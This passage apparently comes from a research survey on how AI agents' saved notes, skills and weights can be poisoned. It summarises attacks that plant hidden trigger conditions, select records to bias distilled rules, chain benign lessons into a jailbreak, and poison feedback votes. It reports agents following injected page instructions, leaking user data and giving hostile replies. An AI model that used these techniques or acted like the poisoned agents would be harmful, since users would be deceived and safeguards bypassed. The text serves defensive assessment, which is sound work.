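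Wang and colleagues gave the agent ten cases before it reflected, then tested it on ordinary tasks. The results below are for GPT-4o. The last two columns show how often later tasks were affected when the researchers removed one part of the process.

| Later tasks | Harmful rule formed | Later tasks affected | Without the disaster | Cases shown, no rule written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 school mathematics questions | 77.4% | 59.1% | 14.6% | 47.1% |
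| 350 medical exam questions | 68.3% | 52.0% | 10.3% | 34.3% |
| 114 requests for software tools | 85.1% | 71.9% | 17.5% | 64.9% |

Distilling the cases into a rule made the attack 7 to 18 percentage points more effective than showing the agent the cases themselves, but most of the effect occurred without distillation. The disaster mattered far more than the rule, since correct but unusual solutions on their own affected only 10–18% of later tasks.

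Newer models were not safer. In a version of OpenClaw to which the researchers had added a module for learning from experience, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6% in mathematics and from 93.1% to 69.4% in medicine. The smallest model tested, GPT-4o-mini, was the least affected, with about 30% of later tasks changed in each field. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models give more weight to the warnings.

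The tool tests counted any abnormal increase in the number of steps as a success, so an unnecessary weather check counts as much as a wrong diagnosis in the medical test. The reflection prompt also asked the model to act as a safety analyst reviewing incidents and to write down the most important principle, which encourages sweeping rules. The researchers kept their prompts the same when they removed the disasters, so the prompt alone can't explain the results, but an agent with a more cautious prompt might write fewer such rules.

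Calling the cases correct is also generous, because the solution may be right but the hurricane is invented. Someone could discover this by comparing the record with real events, but not by checking the solution alone.

The attack also worked poorly when the attacker's cases were only a small part of what the agent reflected on. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

$$\hat{J} = \alpha\,\hat{J}_{\text{edge}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{J}_{\text{benign}}$$

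Here $\hat{J}$ is how often the method appears to work in the batch of records, $\alpha$ is the attacker's share of the batch, and the two terms on the right are the method's success rates in the attacker's cases and in ordinary ones. Suppose going straight to Aldermoor is right in every arranged case but in only 20% of ordinary orders. The method then appears to work 40% of the time if a quarter of the records are arranged, and every time if all of them are. An assessor should find out how many records an agent reflects on at once and whether one user can supply most of them. The second question matters less for Maria if her assistant learns only from her own orders, but arranged cases can still easily make up most of the records in a new account with three orders.

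### Choosing which successes become a skill

A skill usually contains more than a one-line rule and may be a document of procedures, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a whole class of tasks. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can choose up to 15 genuine, verified successes for the agent to learn from and can attach comments to them, but can't change the records themselves.

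The attacker selects tasks in which a particular behaviour occurred naturally and affected the result, and attaches comments that credit the success to that behaviour. The chosen records span several kinds of task, so that the behaviour looks useful in general and the program that writes the skill leaves out the conditions under which the behaviour was right.

The researchers tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two skill-writing systems. AutoSkill retrieves a skill when it seems relevant, while Trace2Skill had the skill loaded for every test. An attack succeeded if the agent gave a wrong answer traceable to the behaviour on a question it had answered correctly without the attack.

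| Task | AutoSkill: attack success | AutoSkill: accuracy | Trace2Skill: attack success | Trace2Skill: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 73.7% | 94% → 24% | 71.1% | 92% → 13% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 17.9% | 80% → 58% | 95.7% | 79% → 4% |
| Write data-analysis code | 30.6% | 54% → 44% | 36.6% | 54% → 36% |

The abstract gives only the 95.7% figure, which comes from a task with two possible answers. Guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 4% means that the skill reversed nearly every answer. The researchers left out categories of question unrelated to the target behaviour, so a normal mix of questions would probably show a smaller drop.

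As with OEP, the genuine experiences did little harm by themselves. When Zhang and colleagues removed the comments that explained each success, AutoSkill's accuracy on the first task was 96%, slightly higher than without any attack. It was also 96% when they kept the comments but stopped arranging the records across kinds of task. Only the coding task showed little difference. The attacker supplied the comments, so an inspector can examine them by reading the skill writer's full input, not just the verified records. Limiting who may attach comments or choose records would remove the access this attack depends on.

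Zhang and colleagues also report how often the agent used the target behaviour, but this is little help in judging the attack, because the paper defines the measure in two different ways and, on the second task with Trace2Skill, the rate was already 98.6% with no attack.

To compare their attack with earlier ones, they first tried the methods of *SkillJack* and *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026), which put the unwanted behaviour into the records more openly. Of 36 attempts, the skill-writing systems rejected 24, kept part of the behaviour in nine and kept all of it in three. Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts with the second method. Yet in the main experiment, that method succeeded on 93.6% of the sentence-meaning questions with the same system. The two experiments may have used different records, but the low retention in the first is not good evidence that skill-writing systems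 reliably reject open attacks.

### Planting a condition through ordinary requests

An attacker who can choose records has considerable power. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) studies an attacker who can only send requests and read the replies. The attacker's goal is a skill with a hidden condition. As with AgentPoison, the agent works normally unless a request contains a trigger. When a request does contain one, the agent completes the task but also does something extra.

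The attacker's requests include examples from which the agent can infer this condition. The agent states the condition in its own words, follows it and finishes the task, and the task record includes all of these steps. A separate program later turns a batch of 40 records into an updated skill. Since the same condition appears in many different tasks, the program treats it as part of the procedure.

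Across two skill-writing systems and four models, from Qwen3-VL to GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on average in 45.6% to 70.6% of triggered tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the original task correctly and also performed the extra action. With GPT-5.5 on Trace2Skill, the agent completed 70.6% of triggered tasks correctly and performed the extra action in every one of them. In tests with Qwen3-VL, the attack did nearly as well as writing the condition directly into the skill, which succeeded in 51.7% of triggered tasks.

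In further tests on SkillOpt, the other skill-writing system, the attack succeeded 39.4% of the time when five of the 40 records came from the attacker. So this attack, unlike OEP, doesn't need the attacker's records to make up most of the batch. The success rate peaked at 51.7% with 20 of the attacker's records and fell to 37.8% with 40, probably because no ordinary records were left to show when the agent should omit the extra action. After up to five later updates with harmless records, the rate was still between 42% and 47%.

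In the experiments, the extra action was a harmless one, adding an identifying code to an answer or a spreadsheet cell. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that replaces the account number on an invoice, but they didn't test whether models would do that. The trigger also has to appear in the victim's request, which would be easier if it were a phrase that a company already uses in its paperwork. Like MINJA, the attack reaches other people only if the system pools several users' records.

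This attack should be the easiest to find by reading. "Always choose Aldermoor" might be a legitimate lesson, but an instruction to add a code to files with a certain label would be odd in a guide to editing spreadsheets. Luo and colleagues say that their malicious skills evade automatic scanners, but they give no counts. They also tested two models trained to act as safeguards. With the smaller one, the attack's success rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3%. With the larger one, it rose from 47.8% to 51.7%.

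### Harmless lessons that work together

Reading rules one at a time doesn't help if the harm comes from their combination. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoBreak, an attack that uses such combinations to get an agent to fulfil requests it would normally refuse. The attacker also makes the final request, so no customer is deceived here.

A language model trained for this attack gives the agent a harmless task and reads the lesson the agent writes afterwards. It then works out what knowledge the real goal still requires and chooses another harmless task to supply it. Once the lessons contain enough of that knowledge, the attacker opens a new session and makes the real request, worded to fit the lessons.

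Yan and colleagues tested the EvoBreak attack on two agent frameworks with GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using two standard collections of harmful requests. It succeeded in 86.1% of trials on average, 24 percentage points more than the best of five other attacks. To separate the effects of the lessons and the wording, they also sent Llama the reworded request alone. This worked in 26–31% of trials, compared with 87–91% for the full attack on the same requests. The original wording combined with the lessons worked in 63–70%.

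The attack's success was limited when the agent kept only a small share of the lessons, and rose most steeply as the set neared completion. This supports the claim that the lessons work jointly. It also means that deleting some of them could weaken the attack, even if the inspector couldn't explain what was wrong with any one of them.

A separate model judged each task and lesson individually. The benignness score is an average of those judgements, so a high score doesn't mean that every item passed. The attacker must also be able to read the agent's lessons. Many products show users their memories, but a company could hide an internal agent's lessons, which would make them harder for users to check.

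### Over-generalisation and filters for malicious text

Agents can draw bad lessons without an attacker. Yan and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2026) in which harmless experience weakened agents' refusals in high-risk settings. Maria could produce the false rule herself by complaining angrily about one late delivery from another supplier. This raises the question of whether these studies describe attacks or an ordinary fault in how agents learn.

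OEP and SkillPoison exploit an ordinary fault, drawing too broad a conclusion from a few cases, but in the comparison tests that fault did little damage without the attacker's additions. In one of the frameworks Wang and colleagues tested, learning from normal experience raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the mathematics questions from 83% to 91%. The harm came when someone selected the cases and gave the agent a strong reason to generalise from them. The query-only attack instead uses distillation mainly to write a hidden condition into the skill, and that condition isn't an exaggerated version of anything useful.

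The distinction matters for filters. A filter that looks for malicious text can catch an instruction to deceive the user, but it has little to catch in a true record of a fast delivery. In the equation that Wang and colleagues use for the memory update, the filter also comes too early:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup R(\hat{H}_t)$$

$M_t$ is again the memory store, $\hat{H}_t$ is the history of tasks after filtering, and $R$ is the reflection step. Any error that $R$ introduces appears only after filtering.

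Checking finished rules helps only partly. The language model that nearly stopped MemoryGraft reduced OEP's effect on mathematics questions only from 59.1% to 40.3%, even though it examined stored memories as well as user input and its instructions specifically mentioned exceptions disguised as general principles. Wang and colleagues don't report how many sound rules it rejected. Lin and colleagues found that the security scanner built into Hermes was much weaker, blocking one of 40 attacks that went through the agent's own learning process.

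It is more useful to check whether the rule holds for tasks other than the ones it came from. When the agent had to search for a wider range of cases before saving a rule, OEP's success in mathematics fell to 37.4%, and when several agents debated the rule first, it fell to 28.9%. Neither method requires knowing whether anyone meant harm. Maria's assistant could compare "always choose Aldermoor" with last year's orders, and the rule would fail whether it came from a dishonest supplier or a hasty inference. The same comparison would miss a rule with a hidden trigger, because last year's orders would not contain the trigger. To catch that kind of rule, someone would have to read it and ask why it includes the condition.

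## Testing whether ordinary use can plant a change in the weights

Assessors can read a distilled rule but not a set of weights, so they mostly have to judge weights by what the model does. They are looking for *weight-level injection*, in which content chosen by an attacker changes the weights and still has an effect after the text has left the context. As with saved notes, text that is still in the context could produce the same behaviour without any change to the weights.

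### The same inputs with updates on and off

The basic test uses two copies of the assistant that start from the same weights and receive the same inputs in the same order. One copy updates its weights as it would in normal service, and the operator turns updating off in the other. The assessor then clears the context, disconnects the text memory and gives both copies the same request. If the updating copy behaves differently from the other over enough repetitions to rule out chance, the change is in the weights.

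Disconnecting the text memory matters because a saved note could otherwise pass for a change in the weights. Some further comparisons help to interpret the result:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Updates on and off, with the conversation still in the context | Updating changed the outcome, directly or through the model's own earlier replies |
| Updates on and off, with context and text memory cleared | The weights carry an effect by themselves |
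| Updates on the suspect text and updates on harmless text | The content matters, and not just the fact of updating |
| Related and unrelated later requests | How far the effect spreads |
| The same account and another account, before and after a restart | Whom the effect reaches and how long it lasts |

Researchers usually score such tests in one of two ways. They either take one *greedy* answer, for which the model picks the most probable next token at each step, or draw ten random answers and count a success if any of them meets the attacker's goal. Best of ten suits an attacker who can regenerate answers repeatedly. The rate for one answer is more informative for someone like Maria, who asks for envelopes only once.

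An operator can run this test easily if each session or user has a separate adapter. If everyone shares one model, the operator has to train two versions, one with the suspect records and one without. Customers can rarely do either, so they depend on the operator's results.

### How far one update reaches

A short formula shows why an update affects some later answers and leaves others alone. For any piece of text, the *gradient* is a list of numbers, one for each weight, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that text more probable. If an update changes the adapter $\phi$ by a small amount $\Delta\phi$, the probability of a later answer $y$ to a request $x$ changes by approximately:

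$$\log p_{\phi+\Delta\phi}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\phi}(y\mid x)\;\approx\;\Delta\phi\cdot\nabla_{\phi}\log p_{\phi}(y\mid x)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. In the simplest kind of training, the update is a small multiple $\eta$ of $g_z$, the gradient of the training text $z$. The right-hand side then becomes $\eta\,(g_z\cdot g_y)$, where $g_y$ is the gradient of the later answer, so the effect is proportional to the overlap between the two gradients.

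Suppose that an adapter had only two weights, and that the assistant trained on a sentence from Aldermoor's page with the gradient (3, 1) and a step of 0.02. All the numbers here are invented:

| Later answer | Probability before | Gradient | Overlap with (3, 1) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order envelopes from Aldermoor at once | 20% | (4, 2) | 14 | 26% |
| Compare suppliers of envelopes first | 80% | (−1, −0.5) | −3.5 | 75% |
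| Give the correct time of a train | 80% | (−1, 3) | 0 | 80% |

For the first answer, 0.02 × 14 is 0.28, which multiplies the probability by about 1.32. The first two answers are the only possible replies to the same request, so their new probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 101% because the formula is an approximation that holds only for small steps. Taking ten of these updates at once would give the first answer a probability well over 300%, so one has to recompute the gradients after each step.

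Cosine similarity and gradient overlap both use a dot product, but cosine similarity compares a new request with stored requests, while gradient overlap compares the training text with a possible answer. Two texts about unrelated subjects can therefore overlap strongly if both depend on the same general habit, such as obeying whatever a document says. Unlike retrieval, an update has no cutoff, and it can make an answer less likely as well as more likely.

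In a memory store, genuine records can outrank a planted one if they match the query more closely. In the weights, later training counteracts a planted change only if that training has a negative overlap with the affected answer. In this example, a thousand updates about train times would leave the new preference for Aldermoor unchanged.

Feng and colleagues use the same formula, summed over the turns of a conversation, to explain their attack. They cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model trains on a question, the overlap with a matching answer is mostly positive or zero. If that holds across turns, training on queries close to a later request should make a full answer to that request more likely.

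### A conversation that changes its own adapter

Feng and colleagues tested an attack on their session-long adapters in which an ordinary user wants an answer the model would normally refuse. Each session has twelve turns. The service updates the adapter after each of the first eleven but doesn't train on the twelfth, which contains the harmful request. The researchers prepared 100 sequences of queries, each aimed at a different harmful request from a standard collection, and sent them to four open-weight models, both with and without updates.

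| Model | One greedy answer, updates off → on | Best of ten, updates off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% → 31% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 13% → 23% | 19% → 43% |
| Average gain | 13.00 points | 22.25 points |

On Qwen3-8B, the same queries succeeded in 59% of cases without any update, so most of the attack's success on that model came from the conversation. Without an update, the queries succeeded much less often on Llama and Gemma, and updating more than doubled the best-of-ten rate on those two models.

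A language model judged whether the answers were harmful. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 96% of 200 answers, and all eight of its errors counted a harmless answer as harmful. The true rates of harmful answers may therefore be slightly lower than measured, both with updates on and with updates off. This should affect the gains less than the rates.

Updating the weights also changes the model's replies during the session, and those replies are still in the context when the final request arrives. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the replies, Feng and colleagues swapped conversations and adapters between the sessions on Qwen3-8B, and also made the final request with no conversation. Each cell gives the rate for one greedy answer, then for the best of ten. In this test, the service skipped queries that the model already predicted well, which hardly changed the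 main results.

| Conversation in the context | Original adapter | Updated adapter |
|---|---|---|
| From the session with updates off | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the session with updates on | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

Most of the best-of-ten gain came from the text of the conversation. Giving the original adapter the conversation from the updating session raised the rate from 67% to 80%, while giving the updated adapter the other conversation raised it only to 71%. For one greedy answer, the updated adapter added 7 points, compared with 1 from the conversation. An assessor who ran only the first comparison would have found an 18-point gain in best of ten but would not have known how much of it could last beyond the conversation.

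In the bottom row, where the context was empty, the updated model gave the harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts for 35% of the requests, compared with 5% for the original model. With a single greedy answer per request, the figures were 8% and 1%. So the adapter alone produced part of the attack's effect, although most of it was lost.

In the service as designed, clearing the conversation ends the session and discards the adapter, so the researchers had to keep the adapter artificially to create this situation. The bottom row would roughly model the next session with an assistant that keeps an adapter for each user, but nobody has yet run these queries against such an assistant.

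The change was also narrow and did little to weaken the model's refusals in general. When Feng and colleagues gave each updated model the final requests from the other 99 sessions, it complied in 2.1% of cases, compared with 1% for the original model and 8% for the final request from its own session.

A safety filter on incoming queries flagged all 100 sequences before the final turn, but a detector based on perplexity (a measure of how well the model predicts a text) missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B.

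### What updates on harmless text do

If any update at all weakened a model's refusals, an assistant that learns in its weights would become less safe through normal work. Feng and colleagues tested this by letting the models answer the attack queries as before while training the adapter on something else. Averaged over the four models, attack success changed as follows compared with no updates:

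| Text the adapter trained on | One greedy answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The attack queries | +13.00 points | +22.25 points |
| Harmful queries about a different subject | +0.25 | +4.5 |
| Harmless queries about the same subject | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Harmless, unrelated instructions | −2.5 | −0.25 |

Results for individual models changed by up to 11 points in either direction, but with 100 requests per model, some of that is probably noise. On average, training on harmless text did not help the attacker. Two other kinds of multi-turn attack, whose earlier queries avoided explicit harmful requests, also showed no consistent gain from updates. This fits the gradient formula, in which an update helps only if it overlaps with the answer the attacker wants, though the experiments did not measure the gradients.

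*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a result that looks less reassuring. In one test, the model took a few training steps on the user's prompt, which contained no added trick, before answering it. Across seven models using LoRA adapters, the average best-of-ten success rate rose from 4% to 17%.

All 50 prompts were clean in this sense, but they were also harmful requests, so the model was training on the words of the same request it should refuse. The result therefore doesn't show that learning from Maria's paper orders would weaken an assistant's refusals.

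The average rise is also less reliable than it looks, because the researchers tried one, two, five and ten training steps and reported the highest rate. Picking the best of four noisy results produces some increase even where there is no real effect. With Qwen3-8B, the rate went from 0% to 16% after one step, then fell to 4% after two and 2% after five. The rate barely changed in the two largest models, with Llama 3 70B rising from 4% to 8% at most and Qwen3-32B staying at 2%. When Antonelli and colleagues repeated the test through a commercial fine-tuning service, on Qwen3-8B and a model with 120 billion parameters, no request succeeded.

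An assessor should still include a training run on harmless text. Without one, the assessor cannot tell whether a change came from the planted content or from the training itself. The effect of training itself could differ between models, as the figures for individual models suggest.

### Votes that change a shared model

The attacks by Feng and colleagues end with the attacker's session, but a model that learns from every user's feedback could pass one user's influence on to all the others. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis*, using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes.

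A user attacking the model can't write training examples, because the developer trains only on answers the model itself produced. But the user can word a request so that the model sometimes gives a true statement and sometimes a false one, and then vote for the false one. If the developer later trains on the votes, the model learns to prefer that answer, and the preference may carry over to ordinary questions. When the researchers tested such requests, GPT-5 gave the false statement about 43% of the time, and the two small models gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

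They simulated the rest. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 examples of feedback, 10% from the attacker and 90% from a public collection of ordinary preferences. They then asked the model new questions without the attacker's wording, so this is a test with the context cleared. Before training, the model chose the attacker's false claim about an invented animal over the correct statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose the false claim in 51%, or in 65% when the attacker had also included the target question in the prompts.

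Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. The 51% therefore means the model lost its preference for the truth, and 65% is a moderate preference for the falsehood. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine quality check before release would not have revealed the attack.

The result was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and for false financial news, up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 had no effect on open answers. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of the answers contained the false claim. *LLM Hypnosis* concludes in its abstract that training on preferences can perform "durable knowledge-level updates". The multiple-choice figures support the conclusion that training changed which statement the model prefers, but a model that doesn't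 repeat a claim unprompted has hardly acquired it as knowledge.

The results were different for insecure code, where the attacker voted for programs that skip a security check when they connect to a website. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does sometimes than to teach it a new concept. If so, Aldermoor would find it easier to promote a habit, such as ordering without comparing prices, than to teach the model a fact about Aldermoor.

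### Whether clean feedback dilutes the attack

In the test with false financial news, a few malicious votes had a large effect even among many honest ones. Hillel and colleagues varied the number of each and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. Before training, the model chose the false headline in 34% of multiple-choice questions. After training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the figure was 73%.

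The paper's explanation, offered as a hypothesis, is that all the poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is "largely orthogonal", meaning that its overlap with the attack is close to zero. The paper does not measure the overlaps. In the two-number example, updates about train times likewise had little or no overlap with the preference for Aldermoor.

The effect may also depend on the order of training. The researchers mixed the poisoned and ordinary feedback into one dataset. O'Neill and colleagues instead trained on facts one after another, and later facts weakened earlier, unrelated ones. A developer that retrains every few hours is closer to the second case, so the experiment with mixed data leaves open whether a vote from Monday still has an effect on Friday.

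The main results also come from a single model with 7 billion parameters, with a cross-check on a second model of the same size. The training method was KTO, which learns from single approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the false choice appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open answers. These rates are far below KTO's 51–65%, though the paper calls the results comparable. The ratio of one poisoned example to 100 clean ones also favors the attacker. A service such as Cursor collects far more feedback, and these results don't show that 100 malicious acceptances would matter there.

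### Poisoned documents in pretraining

Stronger evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. In Souly, Rando and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, a simple effect that is easy to measure.

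More demanding attacks don't seem to work with so few documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether a trigger can still make a coding agent run a malicious command after the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an agent. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the trigger survived all of those stages. With 2,500 documents in a collection of 100 billion tokens, a share 200 times smaller, it worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in the attacker's goal and in how much training followed, but the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to attacks in general.

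O'Neill and colleagues found that, with small weight updates, models trained on bare statements could often recite them without applying them. The newer paper qualifies this finding by showing that a model can learn to act on a plain statement if it gets enough training. In pretraining, documents that stated the link between trigger and action in ordinary prose worked better than documents that demonstrated it.

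Anyone can put a document on the web, so outsiders can influence a model's weights through pretraining. But that change happens during the developer's training run, long before Maria opens her assistant, and it affects everyone who uses the model. An assessor can learn little from it about what a model picks up while in use.

### Narrow and broad spread

The conversation attack changed the answer to one request and almost nothing else, but training can also change behavior well outside its subject. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with security flaws they didn't mention. The trained model gave hostile or harmful replies to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some replies praised the idea that AI should rule over people.

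The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model apparently generalized less from the code than from the attitude it implied, that of an assistant that harms its user. In terms of the formula, gradients for insecure code and for hostile advice can overlap because both depend on this same tendency, although an embedder would rate the texts as unrelated.

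Turner, Soligo and colleagues confirmed the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with narrow subjects other than code, including bad medical advice. Up to 40% of the replies were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a small model with half a billion parameters.

Two differences could explain why Feng and colleagues found so little spread. Their service took at most eleven training steps per session, whereas Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples. It also trained only on what the user wrote, not on the model's answers. Learning to give harmful answers seems more likely to change the model's general behavior than learning to predict harmful questions. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so these explanations are only plausible.

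It matters for the voting attack, which trains the model on its own answers and, in one version, on insecure code. Hillel and colleagues checked that the model kept its general knowledge. That check would not show a change in its attitude to users, so an assessor should add open-ended questions on unrelated subjects to any test of a model that learns from feedback. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that was misaligned only when a trigger was present, and ordinary questions would not have revealed the misalignment.

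### When the user teaches the model to trust documents

A broad change could also come from a well-meaning user. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) studies personal agents that learn from their users' reactions. In the version that changes weights, the original model rates each of the agent's turns as good, neutral or bad, based on the tool result or user reply that followed. It rates each turn three times, and the majority rating becomes the reward for training an adapter.

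Suppose Maria asks her assistant to follow the set-up steps in a file, and thanks it when the printer works. Her thanks reward the assistant for carrying out instructions it found in a document, but the reward doesn't record that she had authorised this for one file only. The researchers gave agents that had learned in this way new outside content containing instructions the user had not authorised. They report that the learning made the agents less resistant to indirect prompt injection.

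The only attack here comes after the learning step, when an outsider uses a page that would have failed against the original assistant. The paper also runs the same kind of feedback through a second mechanism, which writes text skills, so the danger isn't limited to weights. An inspector could at least find the instruction in a skill, though.

### Whether a third party's document can do it

In Maria's case an outsider supplies the text, whereas in the conversation and voting studies above the attacker is the user. To match what researchers have shown for saved notes, a test would have to let an outsider's page change the weights of a user's assistant and then measure the effect in a later session. No published experiment appears to have done this from beginning to end. *Zombie Agents* (2026), for example, defines an agent's state as its weights together with its memory, but holds the weights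 fixed and studies only the memory.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest case, an attack on the way developers train agents. A developer often has a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks on websites, records its actions and trains a cheaper "student" model on the records. An attacker who controls one of the sites hides instructions and a trigger in a page. The teacher follows the instructions, for example by sending user data to an outside address, and the record of that action becomes a training example. The student learns to do the same when it meets the trigger, although the attacker never edited the training data directly.

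In one test, 5% of the teacher's 4,000 records were poisoned, and in another, 2.3% of 54,000. The students were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. According to the paper's abstract, attacks leaked user information with over 80% success after a small number of poisoned demonstrations, and all three kinds of attack were effective. The abstract doesn't give a separate figure for the web-page route. Further training by reinforcement learning improved the students' ordinary work without removing the planted behaviour.

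This shows that an outsider's page can affect the weights through an agent's actions. However, the student is a different model from the one that read the page, and the developer trained it in advance. Systems that retrain a model on records of its own use, such as those of Fallah and colleagues and Trajectory, come closer to making the reader and the student the same model. If such a system kept a record in which the agent had obeyed a hostile page, the agent might learn to repeat that mistake. How often that would happen depends on which records the system rewards or discards.

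A more direct route already exists in research. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a separate network reads a document once and produces an adapter that lets the model answer questions about the document without the text in its context. *Internalizer* (2026) does the same for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The adapters can be prepared in advance and reused for many requests.

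Both papers aim to make answers faster and more accurate. Predicting a document's next token from all the earlier ones also measures whether a model recalls the document more than whether it can use it. But a company that turned its suppliers' pages into adapters would be deliberately putting third-party text into weights. If that text included a false claim about Maria's preferences, the claim would no longer appear in the context, where she could notice it.

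| Study | Who supplied the text or signal | What changed | Test without the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The attacker, as user | An adapter for one session | Yes, by keeping the adapter artificially |
| Hillel and colleagues | The attacker, as user | A model meant to be shared | Yes |
| *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* | A well-meaning user | An agent's adapter | Yes, on new outside content |
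| Boisvert and colleagues | A third party's page | A different model, trained in advance | Yes, when the trigger appears again |
| *Doc-to-LoRA* and *Internalizer* | A document | An adapter for that document | Yes, for accuracy |

Whether Aldermoor's page could change the weights of Maria's own assistant depends first on the update rule. Feng and colleagues' service would not train on a page that a tool fetched, but it would train on one that Maria pasted into her message. If training rewards actions, as it does at Cursor, the page would have to change an order before it could affect the weights. A system that converts documents into adapters would use the page directly.

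The missing experiment would have one assistant of each kind read a page containing a harmless, easily recognised claim, such as a preference for a made-up supplier. In the next session, with an empty context and no text memory, the user would ask the assistant for envelopes. A second copy would go through the same steps with weight updates turned off, and a third would read a neutral page with updates on. The results of Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the claim could carry over if the assistant had acted on it and the system then trained repeatedly on the record. The work of O'Neill and colleagues suggests that the assistant would seldom act on the claim after one reading and one small update.

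## Deciding what may be saved or trained on

A planted claim becomes lasting when an assistant saves it or trains on it, so the developer's best chance to stop it is just before that. For notes, the developer must decide who can trigger a write, whether the user must confirm it, whether the system records the source, whether notes may contain instructions, and how many people one note can affect. Training a model's weights requires similar decisions, but nobody can read what the weights have learned afterwards and correct it.

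### Who can trigger a write

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four channels for writing to an assistant's memory. Only one, a direct instruction to remember something, lets a page both trigger a write and determine its content. In the other three, the model selects what to store.

The simplest restriction is to let only the user's messages trigger a write. Instructions on Aldermoor's page could then no longer make the assistant save a preference. But if the system still summarized each session, the summary could include content from the page, so the developer also has to limit what the summarizing model may use. If Unit 42's travel assistant had summarized only what the user typed, the hidden text would not have reached its memory, but neither would any useful facts it had looked up. One compromise is to store outside content as a statement about its source, such as "Aldermoor's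 website promises two-day delivery." That could be useful to Maria without recording anything about her.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a restriction of this kind by adding a line to the assistant's standing instructions that told it not to form memories in response to requests in outside content. A plain version did little for some models, and GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the planted conversation memories. The researchers then tried two stronger versions. In one, a program called GEPA repeatedly revised the instruction based on its failures. In the other, they kept the plain instruction and tagged all outside content as untrusted. They tested each version against their original attack and against one they had re-optimized with access to the defended prompt.

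| Model | Saved with no defence | Revised instruction (original / adapted attack) | Plain instruction and tags (original / adapted attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
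| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

Neither version is better for every model. The revised instruction seemed very effective on Kimi until the attack was adapted to it, while the tags protected Kimi but not DeepSeek. (The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for the adapted attack on DeepSeek.) An assessor who tests only the original attack could choose the wrong defence.

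With the plain and revised instructions in place, all the models still saved most of what users directly asked them to remember. But direct requests are the easy case, and a rule against learning from documents probably does more harm when the user wants the assistant to remember something from a document, such as the delivery address in a contract.

### Whether the user confirms the write

If the assistant had to ask before saving, Maria could reject a preference she never expressed. ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice appears after the save, so the user has to spot the mistake and undo it. Asking first seems safer, but none of the studies discussed here measures how often people would refuse a planted note.

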